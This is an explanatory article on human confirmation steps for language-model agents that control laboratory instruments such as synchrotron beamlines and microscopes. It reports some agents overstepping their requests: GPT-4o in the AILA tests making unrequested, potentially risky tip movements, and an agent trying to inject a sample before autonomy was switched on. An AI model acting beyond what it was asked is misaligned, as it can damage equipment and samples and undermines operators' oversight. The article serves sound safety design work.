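# Human confirmation before AI-interpreted instructions run on laboratory hardware

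## How a plain-language request becomes an instrument command

Most large scientific instruments run on typed commands. To warm a sample or move it into an X-ray beam, a scientist enters a line of code specific to that machine, so visitors have to learn its commands first. In the past few years, several laboratories have added a large language model that writes the code from a scientist's typed or spoken request. Because the code is sometimes wrong, many of these systems include a confirmation step, in which a person must see and approve the proposed action before it runs on the hardware.

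A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that learns patterns from a large amount of text and uses them to generate new text. *A VISION for an AI Lab Partner* (Brookhaven National Laboratory, 2025) describes using these models not only to answer questions but also to decide what to do and to write the code that drives an instrument. A general-purpose model can write Python, the language commonly used for this work, but its training data includes almost nothing about a particular instrument's commands. Developers therefore list those commands in the prompt, the text sent to the model with each request. The model can't move a motor or turn on a heater directly. It returns text that another program must send to the instrument, and a natural point for a person to review that text is before it is sent.

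Much of the published work comes from synchrotrons, particle accelerators that produce extremely intense X-rays. Beamlines around the accelerator each bring X-rays to a sample and record what comes out the other side. Each beamline has its own motors, detectors, heating stages and quirks, and Pandolfi, Guenzing and colleagues (2026) call each one its own instrument in *Lightfall*, a paper on control software at the Advanced Light Source in Berkeley. A visiting group gets only a few days of beamtime a year, so losing a morning to command syntax is a serious setback, as is overheating the only sample.

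### The layers between a sentence and a motor

The experiment software sits directly below the language model. At Brookhaven, Berkeley and many other synchrotrons, this is Bluesky, a family of Python libraries. A scientist can use Bluesky to specify an experiment, such as moving a motor in steps and reading a detector at each stop, without giving the details of the hardware. Such a procedure is called a "plan", and a component called the RunEngine reads the plan and performs its actions on the equipment. The ISIS Computing Group, at a British neutron source, calls the RunEngine the "conductor". A companion library, Ophyd, gives the hardware readable names. In an example from the Bluesky Project's *Leverage the SciPy Ecosystem*, a device called `left_stage` has an `x` and a `y`, which stand for the lower-level addresses `Left-Mtr-X` and `Left-Mtr-Y`.

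Those addresses belong to the next layer down, the control system, which is usually EPICS (the Experimental Physics and Industrial Control System). EPICS represents a facility as process variables, each a named value for one aspect of a device, such as a temperature, a current or a motor position. Servers called input/output controllers hold the process variables and exchange data with the physical equipment. Other programs on the network can "get" a value, "put" a new one, or ask to be notified when it changes.

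A get only reads a value. A put is normally a state-changing action, one that alters the instrument, the sample or stored data. EPICS can store context next to each value. The sample record in its documentation, for example, is a cavity temperature in degrees Celsius that updates every second and raises a minor alarm at 65. EPICS can also store operating limits, and it has access rules that the documentation describes as basic protection against unintended manipulation. There are many such values to confuse with one another, and Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments*, count more than 230,000 process variables at the Advanced Light Source alone.

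At the lowest level, device controllers turn a requested position into motion. They enforce travel limits, and mechanical stops back them up. Interlocks are separate protections, built into hardware or low-level control, that block a dangerous state whatever command the software sends. For example, an interlock keeps the X-rays off while the door of the experimental enclosure is open. Pandolfi and colleagues stress that these lower layers reject an unsafe command whether it comes from a language model, a human operator or a script.

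The layers below the language model never receive the scientist's sentence. The request reaches the controller as a number for one motor.

### One request through VISION

VISION, short for Virtual Scientific Companion, is a convenient example because its developers published nearly all of it, including the prompts. Potemkin, Soto and colleagues (2023) described a first prototype in *Virtual Scientific Companion for Synchrotron Beamlines*. This section describes the later version, which Mathur, Yager and colleagues (2024) reported in *VISION* and ran at Brookhaven's 11-BM beamline. They used it to watch a thin polymer film change its crystal structure as it warmed, in the first voice-controlled experiment at an X-ray scattering beamline.

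The system consists of "cogs" (short for cognitive blocks) that run in a fixed order. Each cog is a model plus the prompt or tools it needs for one narrow task. For example, a scientist at the workstation might say, "Move sample x to 1.5."

Spoken requests go first to the transcriber, a version of OpenAI's Whisper speech-recognition model, while typed requests skip this stage. The original model misrecognized beamline jargon such as SAXS (small-angle X-ray scattering), so the developers trained it further on synthetic recordings. Around 40 sentences per new term were enough to bring errors on that term close to zero.

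The text then reaches the classifier, which returns a single word assigning the request to the operator (anything involving hardware), the analyst (data processing), the notebook, or one of two existing programs at the beamline. This decision determines whether a request can move anything. For example, "Move sample x to 1.5" goes to the operator, while a remark during the demonstration that a phase transition had appeared at around 255 °C went into a spreadsheet as a note.

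The operator is a code-writing model, Qwen2.5-Coder. Its output exactly matched a reference answer on 77.5 percent of 120 short test commands. The model's prompt is a manual of several pages that lists the permitted functions, their parameters and units, and phrases people might use for each. For this request, the correct command according to the manual is `sam.xabs(1.5)`, which moves the sample to the absolute position 1.5 millimetres. If the scientist had said "by" instead of "to", the correct command would have been `sam.xr(1.5)`, which moves the sample 1.5 millimetres from its current position.

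The manual also gives defaults for details people leave out. "Move" with no direction means along the x axis. A temperature change with no heating rate may run at 30 degrees per minute, the maximum. These defaults are sensible, but a visitor may well not know them.

The server that runs the models now sends the code back to the interface at the beamline. All this takes a few seconds. The interface shows the kind of task the classifier picked and, in an editable box, the code that will run if the user approves it. The user can edit the code or leave it as it is, but nothing goes to Bluesky until they confirm.

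An interface of this kind could also show an interpretation, a statement of what the system took the request to mean, but VISION shows very little of this. The developers instructed the operator model to return code without explanation, so apart from the task label, the user has to work out the interpretation from the code. This is fairly easy for `sam.xabs(1.5)` if the user knows that `abs` stands for absolute, but harder for loops. For the request "Measure the sample for 1s (every 10s), do this for 1 min", one of the models the team tested returned about ten lines of Python with two clocks.

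After confirmation, VISION enters the code in the ordinary Bluesky terminal by simulating keystrokes. This requires no changes to the beamline, and scientists who prefer the terminal can keep using it. Mathur and colleagues call their method "not robust" and suggest sending commands through the Bluesky Queue Server, a service that accepts Bluesky plans and runs them in order. The project's code repository, CFN-softbio's *VISION*, still lists proper integration as work in progress.

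A database records each request, what each cog produced from it, and whether the result reached the beamline hardware. Because users can edit the code before they confirm, the developers can also log the edits and use them to improve the prompts. The edits are also valuable for evaluating a confirmation step, because each one records something a user saw and wanted to change.

### Teaching it a new command

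VISION assembles the manual in the operator's prompt afresh for each request from a file of function descriptions, and a scientist who knows the instrument can add to that file in plain language. In the developers' example, someone types the name of a new function, `wbs()`, and explains aloud that it reports the position of the beamstop, the small block that shields the detector from the direct beam. Another cog, the refiner, turns the explanation into a structured entry that pairs an example request with its code. The scientist checks the entry, edits it if necessary, and confirms it. From then on, any user who asks where the beamstop is will get `wbs()` as the proposed code.

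So VISION has a second confirmation step, with wider effects than approving a single motor move. Approving a function description changes what the model proposes to everyone who later asks for something similar, and a mistake in the entry will recur until someone traces it. The repository recommends this spoken route for quick additions during an experiment. For setting up a new instrument, it recommends editing the file directly, where there is room for parameter types, warnings and several sample phrasings.

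### What the other protections do

Human confirmation does a different job from limits, interlocks and stop buttons, though people who build these systems tend to discuss them together. In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) draw on several deployments at the Advanced Photon Source near Chicago and advise treating an AI agent as a fallible operator, never as a safety controller. Physical limits belong in firmware or the control system, where the model's behaviour cannot affect them. Human confirmation is an additional safeguard for consequential or irreversible actions.

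An automatic check is a fixed rule, limit or simulation that can reject an action without a person. Osprey, a platform for AI agents now in use at several accelerators, checks each proposed write against a list of permitted channels and the range allowed for each. Such a check is fast and consistent, but it can only apply rules that somebody thought to write down. An interlock covers even fewer cases but is much harder to bypass.

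The literature uses the term "interlock" loosely. Du and colleagues call the Queue Server's rejection of writes during a scan a "safety interlock", but they also point out that it covers only requests that pass through the Queue Server, not a second program writing to EPICS directly or an operator moving a motor by hand. By the stricter definition, it is therefore an automatic check, and a designer who treated it as an interlock would overestimate the protection it provides.

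An emergency stop halts an action only after it has started, so it cannot restore a sample that has spent ten seconds at the wrong temperature. It should also not depend on the language model. When a user asks VISION to stop a measurement, the operator's prompt calls for a reply telling the user to press Ctrl+C in the Bluesky terminal, along with two commands to abort the run and turn off the beam. That advice is reasonable, but a person in a hurry is better off already knowing it.

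A confirmation step comes before the action, depends on human judgement, and is a matter of software policy. It can be missing altogether. BAIT MCP, a program at the Advanced Photon Source that passes an agent's commands to the Queue Server, has no approval gate because its developers want the gate in the program where the operator is working. Du and colleagues warn that if that program has no gate either, the hardware will move without review. Lightfall, the Berkeley platform, asks a yes-or-no question before large motor moves. Pandolfi and colleagues state that the agent and its confirmations are not part of the system that protects people and equipment, though they reduce mistakes and leave a record of who did what.

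### From single commands to whole experiments

VISION, from December 2024, handles roughly one request, one piece of code and one approval at a time. By 2026, agents at several facilities were writing multi-step plans, which list in order the steps and parameters for a complete measurement and often include many Bluesky-style procedures. At the Advanced Light Source, an assistant built on Osprey turns a single request into such a plan, and an operator must approve anything that writes to the control system. At the Advanced Photon Source, a tool under development called AutoPILOT drafts commands for the user to review before they enter the queue.

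Some requests now lead to actions that nobody could have listed in advance. In May 2026, a scientist using Lightfall asked in two sentences for an autonomous scan over two motors. The agent set up and started a separate optimisation service, which then chose each new position based on the measurements so far. A person can approve the ranges of such a scan before it starts, but not the individual moves, because the service hasn't chosen them yet.

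The lower layers of control largely protect equipment from damage, but they can't detect a valid command that differs from what the scientist meant. For example, VISION's manual also lists "tilt sample by 10 degrees" among its sample phrases for setting an absolute angle of incidence. A model that followed this entry would move a sample from 5 degrees to 10, although the scientist's words call for 15. If both angles are within the allowed range, Bluesky will run the command, EPICS will accept the value, and no interlock will trip. Only the scientist, who sees `sam.thabs(10)` and a button, knows which angle was meant, so catching the error depends on that person noticing it before approving the command.

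## Errors the confirmation step has to catch

The tilt mistake starts with a misleading phrase in a prompt, but a request can go wrong at any stage between the scientist and the motor. The table lists the errors in the order they arise. Its examples are hypothetical unless the text below cites a source.

| Error | Example | Possible harm | Reversible? | Shows in the interpretation? | Shows in the code? |
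|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misheard word | "250 degrees" for "215 degrees" | Overheated sample | No | Yes, if it includes the number | Yes |
| Wrong tool | A remark about a weak signal treated as a hardware command | Extra X-ray dose | No | Yes, in the task label | Yes |
| Wrong function or motor | The beamstop moves instead of the sample | Direct beam hits the detector | Often not | Only if it names the device that will move | Yes |
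| Wrong sign, unit or reference | "Move by 10" becomes "move to 10" | Collision | Yes, if nothing was in the way | Only if it gives the start and end positions | Yes, to someone who knows the commands |
| Wrong loop or wait | Eleven steps instead of ten | Excess dose, reagent used up | No | Rarely | Yes, after some arithmetic |
| Value the user never gave | Heating at the maximum rate | Altered or overheated sample | No | Only if it marks the value as an assumption | Sometimes, as an ordinary number |
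| False belief about the instrument | No sample in the holder | Wasted run, collision | Depends on what happens next | No | No |
| Action beyond the request | An extra tip movement | Broken tip, scratched sample | No | Often not | Yes, as extra lines |

An operator can usually reverse a wrong sample movement if the sample hit nothing, but cannot undo the effects of heat or X-ray dose. X-rays damage many soft materials, so a second measurement at the same spot records an altered sample. VISION's prompt includes a note about this problem, with a suggestion to shift the sample between exposures, for example by 0.2 millimetres.

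### Misheard words and misrouted requests

Mathur and colleagues report that Whisper, VISION's speech model, gets about nine words in a hundred wrong on a standard English test. They retrained it to handle beamline jargon, but a garbled technical term is usually easy to spot, while a wrong number may look reasonable. If Whisper transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty", the wrong number goes into both the interpretation and the code. Because the two agree, the user can catch the error only by remembering what they said.

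The next error is a request that goes to the wrong tool. Mathur and colleagues measured VISION's classifier by its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a category receives requests that don't belong to it or misses ones that do. On 99 test cases in 2024, the best model reached 0.96. Qwen2, the smaller and faster model they list as VISION's classifier, scored 0.81 with the same type of prompt.

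Two of the best model's four mistakes sent the user's input to the operator, which writes hardware code. One of these inputs was "The signal is very weak, we can't really see the peaks", which should have opened a data viewer. A code-writing model could easily respond to it with a longer exposure. The opposite mistake can also do harm. If the classifier files "cool the sample down" as a notebook entry, the sample stays hot, and the user sees no dangerous command to reject.

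How often an AI assistant sends a task to the wrong agent depends heavily on the model it uses. In *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents*, Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025) tested an assistant called AILA on a real atomic force microscope, which maps a surface with a fine tip. AILA hands each task to either an agent that runs the microscope or one that analyses data. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AILA chose the wrong agent 28.3 percent of the time, compared with 1.3 percent with GPT-4o. Both models date from 2024.

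### Wrong commands, numbers and loops

The AI can choose a wrong function that looks harmless. In VISION, `sam.measure(5)` exposes the sample for five seconds and saves the data, while `sam.snap(5)` makes the same exposure without saving anything. A user who approves `sam.snap(5)` by mistake exposes the sample to the beam and gets no saved measurement. If the sample degrades in the beam, that may have been the only good exposure.

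A function can also reach the right value in the wrong way. In *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026), language models operated a microscope that images individual atoms with a sharp metal tip. One task was to reshape the tip by "shaking" it, or repeatedly pressing it into the surface. The agent used a gradual ramp to reach the shaking amplitude, and each shake lasted far longer than it had planned. A reviewer who checked only the amplitude would have missed the error, but the operator noticed and corrected it.

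Signs and units are easy to get wrong even for people who know the equipment. *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* (Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues, 2024) describes a researcher at the Hein Lab, an automated chemistry laboratory in Vancouver, who typed a minus sign instead of a plus in a location while setting up the paper's safety software. VISION's manual gives millimetres as the unit for a relative change in incident angle. The sample phrase beneath it uses degrees, so the model will probably write the right command, but a user who looks up the unit will find the wrong one.

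A small change to one coordinate can cause a collision. In a test by Wattoo et al. on a cheap replica of the laboratory, a colleague deliberately changed the height of a pickup location from 0.10 to 0.08, and the robot arm drove the vial it was holding into the platform. Neither number looks wrong on its own, so a reviewer would need to know the height of the platform or see the movement drawn to scale to catch the error.

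Loops require more work to check. VISION's prompt contains worked examples for the model to imitate, and one of them asks for ten-second measurements while the sample moves up in steps of 0.5 millimetres "until you reach 5 mm". The example answer begins with this line:

`for _ in np.arange(0, 5+0.5, 0.5):`

This loop runs eleven times, so the sample travels 5.5 millimetres. It also moves the sample before each measurement, so it never measures the starting point. The user may also have meant position 5 on the motor's scale, which is a different place unless the sample started at zero.

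Another example asks for a five-second measurement every ten seconds, with a ten-minute wait, "forever". The answer is `sam.measureTimeSeries(5, 9999, 10)`, which omits the ten-minute wait. The count of 9,999 is meant to keep the series running until the user stops it, but if nobody does, the sample receives nearly 14 hours of exposure.

A third example raises the temperature by two degrees and waits until the reading has risen the full two degrees. If the heating stage settles a twentieth of a degree short, the loop never ends and the sample stays hot. Elsewhere the manual advises allowing a small tolerance for this situation. In all three cases the error is visible in the code, but finding it means working through the loop by hand, which few people will do for a request they consider routine.

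### How often VISION's code was wrong

Qwen2.5-Coder scored 77.5 percent on the 120 short commands, at the low end of the better models in 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, matching a reference answer exactly 83.3 percent of the time. Models with fewer than about 13 billion parameters scored between 21 and 52 percent. On six longer programs with loops or conditions, no model matched more than two.

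Some of the code counted as wrong in these figures is correct. For example, one request was for a scan of the incident angle from 0.05 to 1.5 degrees in steps of 0.02. A reference answer used `angle` as the loop variable, while Qwen2.5-Coder used `theta`. The beamline would make the same measurements, but the answer fails because the text differs. An answer also fails if it has extra spaces, or if it has `0.5` where the reference has `exposure_time=0.5`.

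The developers also reported a less strict measure, the normalised Levenshtein distance. It is the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. The harmless `theta` version, which renames a variable, scored 0.097 against one reference and 0.214 against another. Changing `sam.xr(1.5)` to `sam.xr(-1.5)` sends the sample in the opposite direction, but it changes one character out of twelve and so scores 0.083, which counts as closer to correct than the renamed variable.

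On the other hand, Qwen2.5-Coder's accuracy on new requests could well be lower than measured, because the developers used the same 120 commands to improve the prompt, guided mainly by that model's mistakes. The reference answers are not perfect either. Both of those printed for the angle scan end at 1.51 degrees instead of the 1.5 the user asked for.

The VISION scores are out of date. Newer models do better, including on EnvTrace, a later test that runs the code on a simulated beamline. In *From Prompts to Protocols*, Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz (2026) tested an agent built on Claude 4.6 models that designs complete procedures for a simulated laboratory. Of 65 attempts at colour-mixing tasks, 63 needed no correction. One of the failures was a missing line that would have stopped the program and, in a real laboratory, wasted a few minutes. The other was a procedure that mixed the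 colours without first fetching a beaker, which could have poured dye over real equipment.

### Values nobody gave

If a user asks for 250 degrees and VISION adds its default heating rate, the code contains `sam.setLinkamRate(30)`, and nothing shows that the user didn't choose the 30. A polymer film that warms at 30 degrees per minute instead of 2 may crystallise differently, and cooling it again won't necessarily restore the original structure.

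If the model leaves out the heating rate, the stage uses whichever rate somebody set last, so `sam.setLinkamTemperature(250)` could heat the sample slowly or as fast as the stage allows. Similarly, `sam.xabs(1.5)` moves the sample to 1.5 millimetres from an origin that any user can redefine, so the physical destination depends on where a user last set the origin, perhaps during someone else's shift.

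### False beliefs about the instrument

Correct code can still produce the wrong result because of the state of the equipment. During the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the motor that carries the microscope tip across the sample jammed. Nobody had told the agent about the jam, so when it noticed strange behaviour, it guessed that the tip had moved off the crystal onto the surrounding glue and ordered longer moves. Even after the operator explained the jam and raised the motor's voltage, 6,000 commanded steps moved the tip only about 6.5 nanometres. When the motor was working properly, the agent had reached a new region in a few thousand steps. A confirmation screen would have shown the correct number of steps, but the tip would not have gone where the reviewer expected.

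A person may hold the same false belief as the agent. Cheng and colleagues bent a tip on purpose and installed it without telling the agent. The agent found that something was wrong and eventually gave up, but it never identified the bend. An expert then took over and couldn't get a full atomic image either. The researchers accept that the available measurements may not have been enough to identify the cause.

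Sometimes the outcome is unpredictable even when everyone's beliefs are correct. In another run, the agent applied two identical voltage pulses to a tip, and the first made it worse while the second sharpened it. A reviewer asked to approve such a pulse can only judge whether the tip is in bad enough condition to justify the risk.

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) reports simpler errors of this kind. An agent made 465 tool calls during the main part of a laboratory campaign, and automatic checks refused or deferred twelve of them. Three were exact repeats of another call, and three would have spent budget on a well (a small sample compartment in a plate) that was already in the queue. The agent also resubmitted a well while someone was operating the instrument directly through the manufacturer's software. A reviewer who saw only that call would have had no reason to reject it. Software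 can check some of the agent's assumptions, such as whether a sample is mounted, before asking a person to confirm.

Other beliefs are hard to test because the hardware gives no signal. Wattoo and colleagues used a replica laboratory whose gripper could not sense whether it was holding anything. When their colleague removed the command to pick up a vial, the arm went through the rest of the experiment without the vial. One of the two arms also skipped any move it couldn't calculate a path for, without reporting an error. If the skipped move was a detour around an obstacle, the arm could hit the obstacle on its way to the next position.

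### Actions beyond the request

In one of AILA's tests, GPT-4o was told only to change the cantilever, but it also made tip movements that Mandal and colleagues describe as potentially risky. In another, it took an image and calculated friction as requested, then took further actions. The researchers call this behaviour "sleepwalking" and saw it in more than one model. They report no damage, but a tip that moves at the wrong moment can break or scratch the sample. AILA had no step for a person to review such actions.

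An extra action that wasn't requested is probably the easiest serious error to catch in short code, because the reviewer only needs to check whether each line relates to the request. It is much harder to catch in an interpretation that only paraphrases the request, because the paraphrase won't include the extra action.

### Reported accidents and failed runs

The best-documented damage in automated laboratories comes from ordinary programming mistakes and mechanical faults. At the Hein Lab, the glass door of a powder dispenser broke more than once because a programmer had left out the command `open_door()`. A researcher there also told Wattoo and colleagues about driving a robot arm into nearby equipment. Mulichak (2013) reported in *Robot end effector damaged* that a stuck pin at an Advanced Photon Source beamline caused a collision that damaged the sample-handling robot's gripper. Automatic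 sample mounting was unavailable, possibly for a week, while the gripper was away for repair.

No language model was involved in these accidents, but a model could easily omit the command to open a door, and a missing line is harder to notice than a wrong one. The stuck pin is different because the command may have been correct, so reading it would not have helped.

Wattoo and colleagues also had their colleague introduce 16 deliberate bugs, mostly by changing a line or two of code. They judged that six could break expensive equipment, six could damage the surroundings or cheaper objects, one could break glassware, and three would waste chemicals. These results show how much harm a small edit can do, but not how often such mistakes occur in normal work.

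At the A-Lab in Berkeley, where robots make and test new materials overnight, typical problems include a jammed rack, a spilled sample or an ingredient running out. The system stops and alerts a graduate student, who can try to fix the problem from bed (Sisson, 2026, *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*). Automata (2026), a company that sells laboratory automation, attributes roughly 80 percent of its robot-arm errors to misplaced plates, racks and other labware. The figure comes from an advertisement for a camera system that detects misplaced labware, so it deserves some caution, but it fits the other accounts. These errors come largely from wrong assumptions about where things are, and checking the interpretation or the code would not reveal them.

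The consequences of a collision vary widely. Most of the damage can be repaired, but the sample may be lost. Science Jubilee, a project that adapts an open-source machine for laboratory work, warns users that they will almost certainly crash it, with outcomes ranging from a restart to thousands of dollars of damage, chemical spills or crushed fingers. The instructions for a sample changer at the ESRF, the European synchrotron in Grenoble, tell users to bend the needle back into shape or fetch a replacement from a cupboard. Hamilton's *My Run Stopped Early (power outage, collision, abort) on My Microlab Prep* recommends recalibrating the pipetting tools after any collision, and Agilent's *Bravo Platform User Guide* warns that a pipetting robot's mounts may need retightening.

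Time is the main documented loss from runs controlled by language models. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, an agent spent 222 minutes trying to prepare a microscope tip, failed to find a clean patch of sample, and suggested replacing or reshaping the tip. A person rotated the sample holder by 120 degrees, which the agent could not do, and the agent finished 29 minutes later. The tip had probably been close to usable already. If someone had approved the agent's suggestion, they might have discarded a good tip and started again.

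That run failed visibly, but *AEGIS* (2026), a paper on checking the work of liquid-handling robots, warns of runs that fail without raising an error, either because the procedure was wrong for the experiment or because the robot carried it out incorrectly. When software uses each result to choose the next experiment, the bad data influence everything that follows. If the system records an empty vial as a real result, the next several experiments can go in the wrong direction before anyone notices, which is worse than losing one measurement to a spilled sample.

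## Deciding which actions need approval

An AI agent running an instrument spends much of its time looking things up. The agent in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* made 465 tool calls during a campaign that used only 20 injections of sample. A person who had to approve all 465 would probably stop reading them long before reaching one that mattered. The designer of a confirmation step therefore has to choose which actions need approval, based mainly on what would happen if an action were wrong.

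### Sorting actions by consequence

Control software usually separates read commands from write commands, but write commands include both nudging an empty stage and melting the only sample. The table below therefore divides them by how hard a mistake would be to correct.

| Kind of action | Examples | Reasonable default |
|---|---|---|
| Only reads | Checking a motor position, the queue or old data | Run without asking |
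| Cheap to undo | Moving a stage through clear space, adding a plan to a stopped queue | Run within fixed limits and log it |
| Consumes or alters a sample | X-ray exposure, heating, injecting, dispensing a reagent | Ask, either singly or as part of a plan |
| Can damage equipment | Moving a robot arm near an obstacle, pressing a microscope tip into a surface | Ask each time, after automatic checks |
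| Off limits to the agent | Raising its own budget, changing safety limits, deleting raw data | Give it no access |

The same command can belong in different rows. In VISION, `sam.setLinkamTemperature(30)` may do nothing to a polymer film that `sam.setLinkamTemperature(250)` would melt.

Some actions that appear only to read data aren't harmless either. For example, VISION's `sam.snap(5)` saves no data but still exposes the sample. Du and colleagues explain that at the Advanced Photon Source, the accelerator's power-supply currents must be sampled too fast to archive continuously, so an agent has to configure and fire a trigger before it can read them. Software should therefore classify an action by its name, its parameters and the state of the instrument. If it can't tell which row applies, it is safer to assume the more serious one.

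The actions in the last row of the table need no confirmation step because the agent should have no way to attempt them, which also means a tired reviewer can't approve a dangerous one by mistake. The agent in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* cannot approve its own campaign, delete records or alter the history of its tool calls. Du and colleagues recommend a dedicated EPICS gateway, a server between the agent's computer and the control system. It gives the agent read-only access by default and allows writes only to the channels a particular job needs. Changing the agent's code doesn't lift the restriction. The developers of one trapped-ion system similarly withheld some hardware from their agent.

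### Recommendations from the Advanced Photon Source and PUDA

In their design principles, Du and colleagues call for software that can offer a confirmation mode for actions that change the instrument's state, cannot be undone, or may affect data on the host computer. In their later security advice, they say that "consequential or irreversible" instrument actions, and any operation that modifies host data, should require confirmation.

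The two versions differ on actions such as a routine motor move, which changes the instrument's state but is easy to reverse. The first lets an operator choose to have the software require approval for such a move, while the second doesn't require approval. AutoPILOT, the facility's drafting tool, takes the broader approach and has the user review every state-changing action.

Both versions include host data, which is easy to forget when thinking about motors and heaters. If an X-ray measurement has used up the sample, overwriting the raw file loses the experiment, just as overheating the sample would have.

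The accelerator needs stricter treatment than a single beamline, because every beamline depends on it and its control system has a few million channels. Most agent work there is read-only. Agents can write to the control system only as part of well-defined measurement procedures, such as a magnet scan that measures the quality of the electron beam. The agent chooses the settings for an existing routine and starts it. For services across the whole facility, Du and colleagues suggest starting with read-only access, then letting agents propose actions for a person to review, and only later letting them run selected procedures.

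*PUDA* (Ren, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes software that lets agents operate laboratory devices through typed commands. For higher-risk work, the paper suggests that the agent draft a procedure, explain it and wait for approval before sending commands that move instruments, apply voltage, heat a reactor or consume samples.

This list is easier to program than "consequential", since a developer can mark each command by its physical effect. But it includes moving instruments, which is most of what a laboratory robot does. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, an agent dispenses a viscous liquid, weighs it, adjusts the volume and tries again until the weight is close enough. If every dispense needed approval, somebody would have to stay with the robot for the whole loop, so automating the pipetting would save them little time.

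### A rule for when to ask

A rough way to decide whether a question is worth asking is to compare what it saves with what it costs. Ask when:

p × h × L > c

Here p is the chance the proposed action is wrong, h is the chance the reviewer notices a wrong action, L is the loss if the wrong action runs, and c is the burden of asking. Asking prevents the loss only when the action is wrong and the reviewer notices, so it saves p × h × L on average.

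Suppose, hypothetically, that 2 percent of actions are wrong, the reviewer notices half of the wrong ones, and each approval request takes half a minute. If a wrong action would waste an eight-hour shift, asking saves 0.02 × 0.5 × 480 = 4.8 minutes on average, far more than the half-minute it takes. If a wrong action would waste only the minute needed to move a motor back, asking saves 0.01 minutes and isn't worth it. Asking saves time overall when a wrong action would waste more than 50 minutes.

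A p of 2 percent is at least plausible for a recent agent on familiar tasks. The error rate in Angelopoulos and colleagues' colour-mixing tests was about 3 percent. The value of h is harder to guess, and the rule's biggest weakness is that it treats h as fixed. Each extra question tends to lower h for all the others, because people pay less attention when software asks them to approve many mostly harmless actions, an effect called approval fatigue.

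Suppose that a hundred questions a day about trivial motor moves lower h from 0.5 to 0.1. The question about the eight-hour loss then saves 0.96 minutes instead of 4.8, although the action is the same. If h falls to 0.05, the question saves only 0.48 minutes, and under the rule it is no longer worth asking. The designer should keep that question and drop the trivial ones so that h can recover.

The rule also leaves out the time wasted when a reviewer rejects a correct action. If automatic checks run first, p should include only the errors that get past them. An average is a poor guide when one loss would end the project. A group with a single irreplaceable crystal should probably require approval for any action that could destroy it, whatever the result of the calculation.

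### Commands, plans and campaigns

A designer also has to decide how much each approval covers. An approval could cover one command, a plan for a whole measurement, or the limits within which the agent makes its own choices during a campaign.

Someone who approves one command at a time sees exactly what will run next and can check it against the current state of the instrument. But they may miss problems that build up over several commands, such as ten exposures that each look reasonable but together destroy the sample. A full plan shows the total dose, the duration and the order of the steps, so a reviewer is more likely to notice a missing step, such as the robot never fetching a beaker it needs. But the instrument's state may have changed by the time the later steps run.

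A person who approves a campaign approves its goal, method and limits, but doesn't see most of the individual choices beforehand. This review can catch a badly chosen method but not a poor choice of sample within the limits, and it relies on software to enforce those limits.

The boundary between a command and a plan depends partly on how the developers built the tools. In a session at the Advanced Photon Source, a scientist asked for a fine scan around the centre of an interface between two regions of a device. The agent found the interface in earlier images, fitted a line to it, calculated the centre and made one call to a tool named `acquire_fine_scan`. Du and colleagues recommend broad tools like this because they leave the agent fewer low-level steps to get wrong. Broad tools also reduce the number of approval requests, since one approval can cover the motor movements, shutter and detector,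 provided the developers have already tested the sequence.

Some laboratories run too many commands for anyone to approve them one by one. AutoDNA, an automated molecular biology laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, carried out 11,382 hardware operations to store a message in DNA and read it back, according to 江 (2026), in *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世*. At half a minute each, approving them would take about 95 hours. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* describes a collaboration between OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks that tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures in two months. Approving each mixture at the same rate would take around five hours a day, including weekends.

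These levels can be combined. A person might approve a plan in the morning and have the software require confirmation again just before the one step that heats the sample. The person then gets a last look at the instrument when it matters most, and has only one extra question to answer.

### A campaign approved in advance

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (November 2026) describes a University of Toronto group's trial of campaign approval on real equipment. Their instrument combined liquid chromatography, which separates a mixture, with mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass. They wanted to find which oxidant best turned p-toluidine into an azo dye. The agent proposed the experiment and chemists reviewed it. People then pipetted 28 wells by hand, covering six oxidant systems in four amounts each, plus four controls.

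The agent drafted limits for the campaign, and the interface displayed a card listing the wells the agent could sample, the objective, the measurement method and the maximum number of injections, with buttons to approve or deny. The software tested the method against the instrument's requirements before showing the card, so a method that couldn't run never reached the reviewer. After approval, the agent picked a well, interpreted the result and picked the next one without asking again. The software checked every submission against the approved limits.

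A separate switch controlled whether the agent could act on its own. At one point the agent tried to inject a sample before the researcher had turned the switch on. The software refused, and the agent posted the request in the project's chat for the researcher to consider. This was one of the 12 automatic refusals, all in the first 52 minutes. Later, the researcher sent no messages for 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results.

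Potassium permanganate produced more than ten times as much dye as any other oxidant. A separate analysis with the manufacturer's software gave the same result, and three chemists independently judged that the agent had identified the product correctly. Two wells gave no usable data, and the agent flagged both as possible failed sample transfers.

About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher decided to measure every well and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went directly into the campaign record, outside the approval step. The campaign ended up using exactly 20 injections, so the original limit would have been enough, but an approved limit offers little protection if it can be changed in the database without approval. Because people often change their minds once results start to come in, a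 campaign interface needs an amendment button from the start.

The card also didn't cover all of the agent's injections. With the switch on, the agent could submit single injections directly, and it submitted 11 before the researcher approved the campaign. These didn't count towards the limit, so the approved limits applied to 20 of the agent's 31 injections.

Even so, approving the campaign as a whole made sense for this instrument. Each injection normally used 0.2 microlitres of sample, and the researchers assumed about 15 minutes per measurement in their later simulations. With the invented values of p, h and c above, a question before each injection would save 0.02 × 0.5 × 15 = 0.15 minutes, which is less time than the question takes. A wrong method applied to all 20 injections would waste 300 minutes, so a question about the method would save 3 minutes. The result would be different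 for a beamline where every measurement damages the sample.

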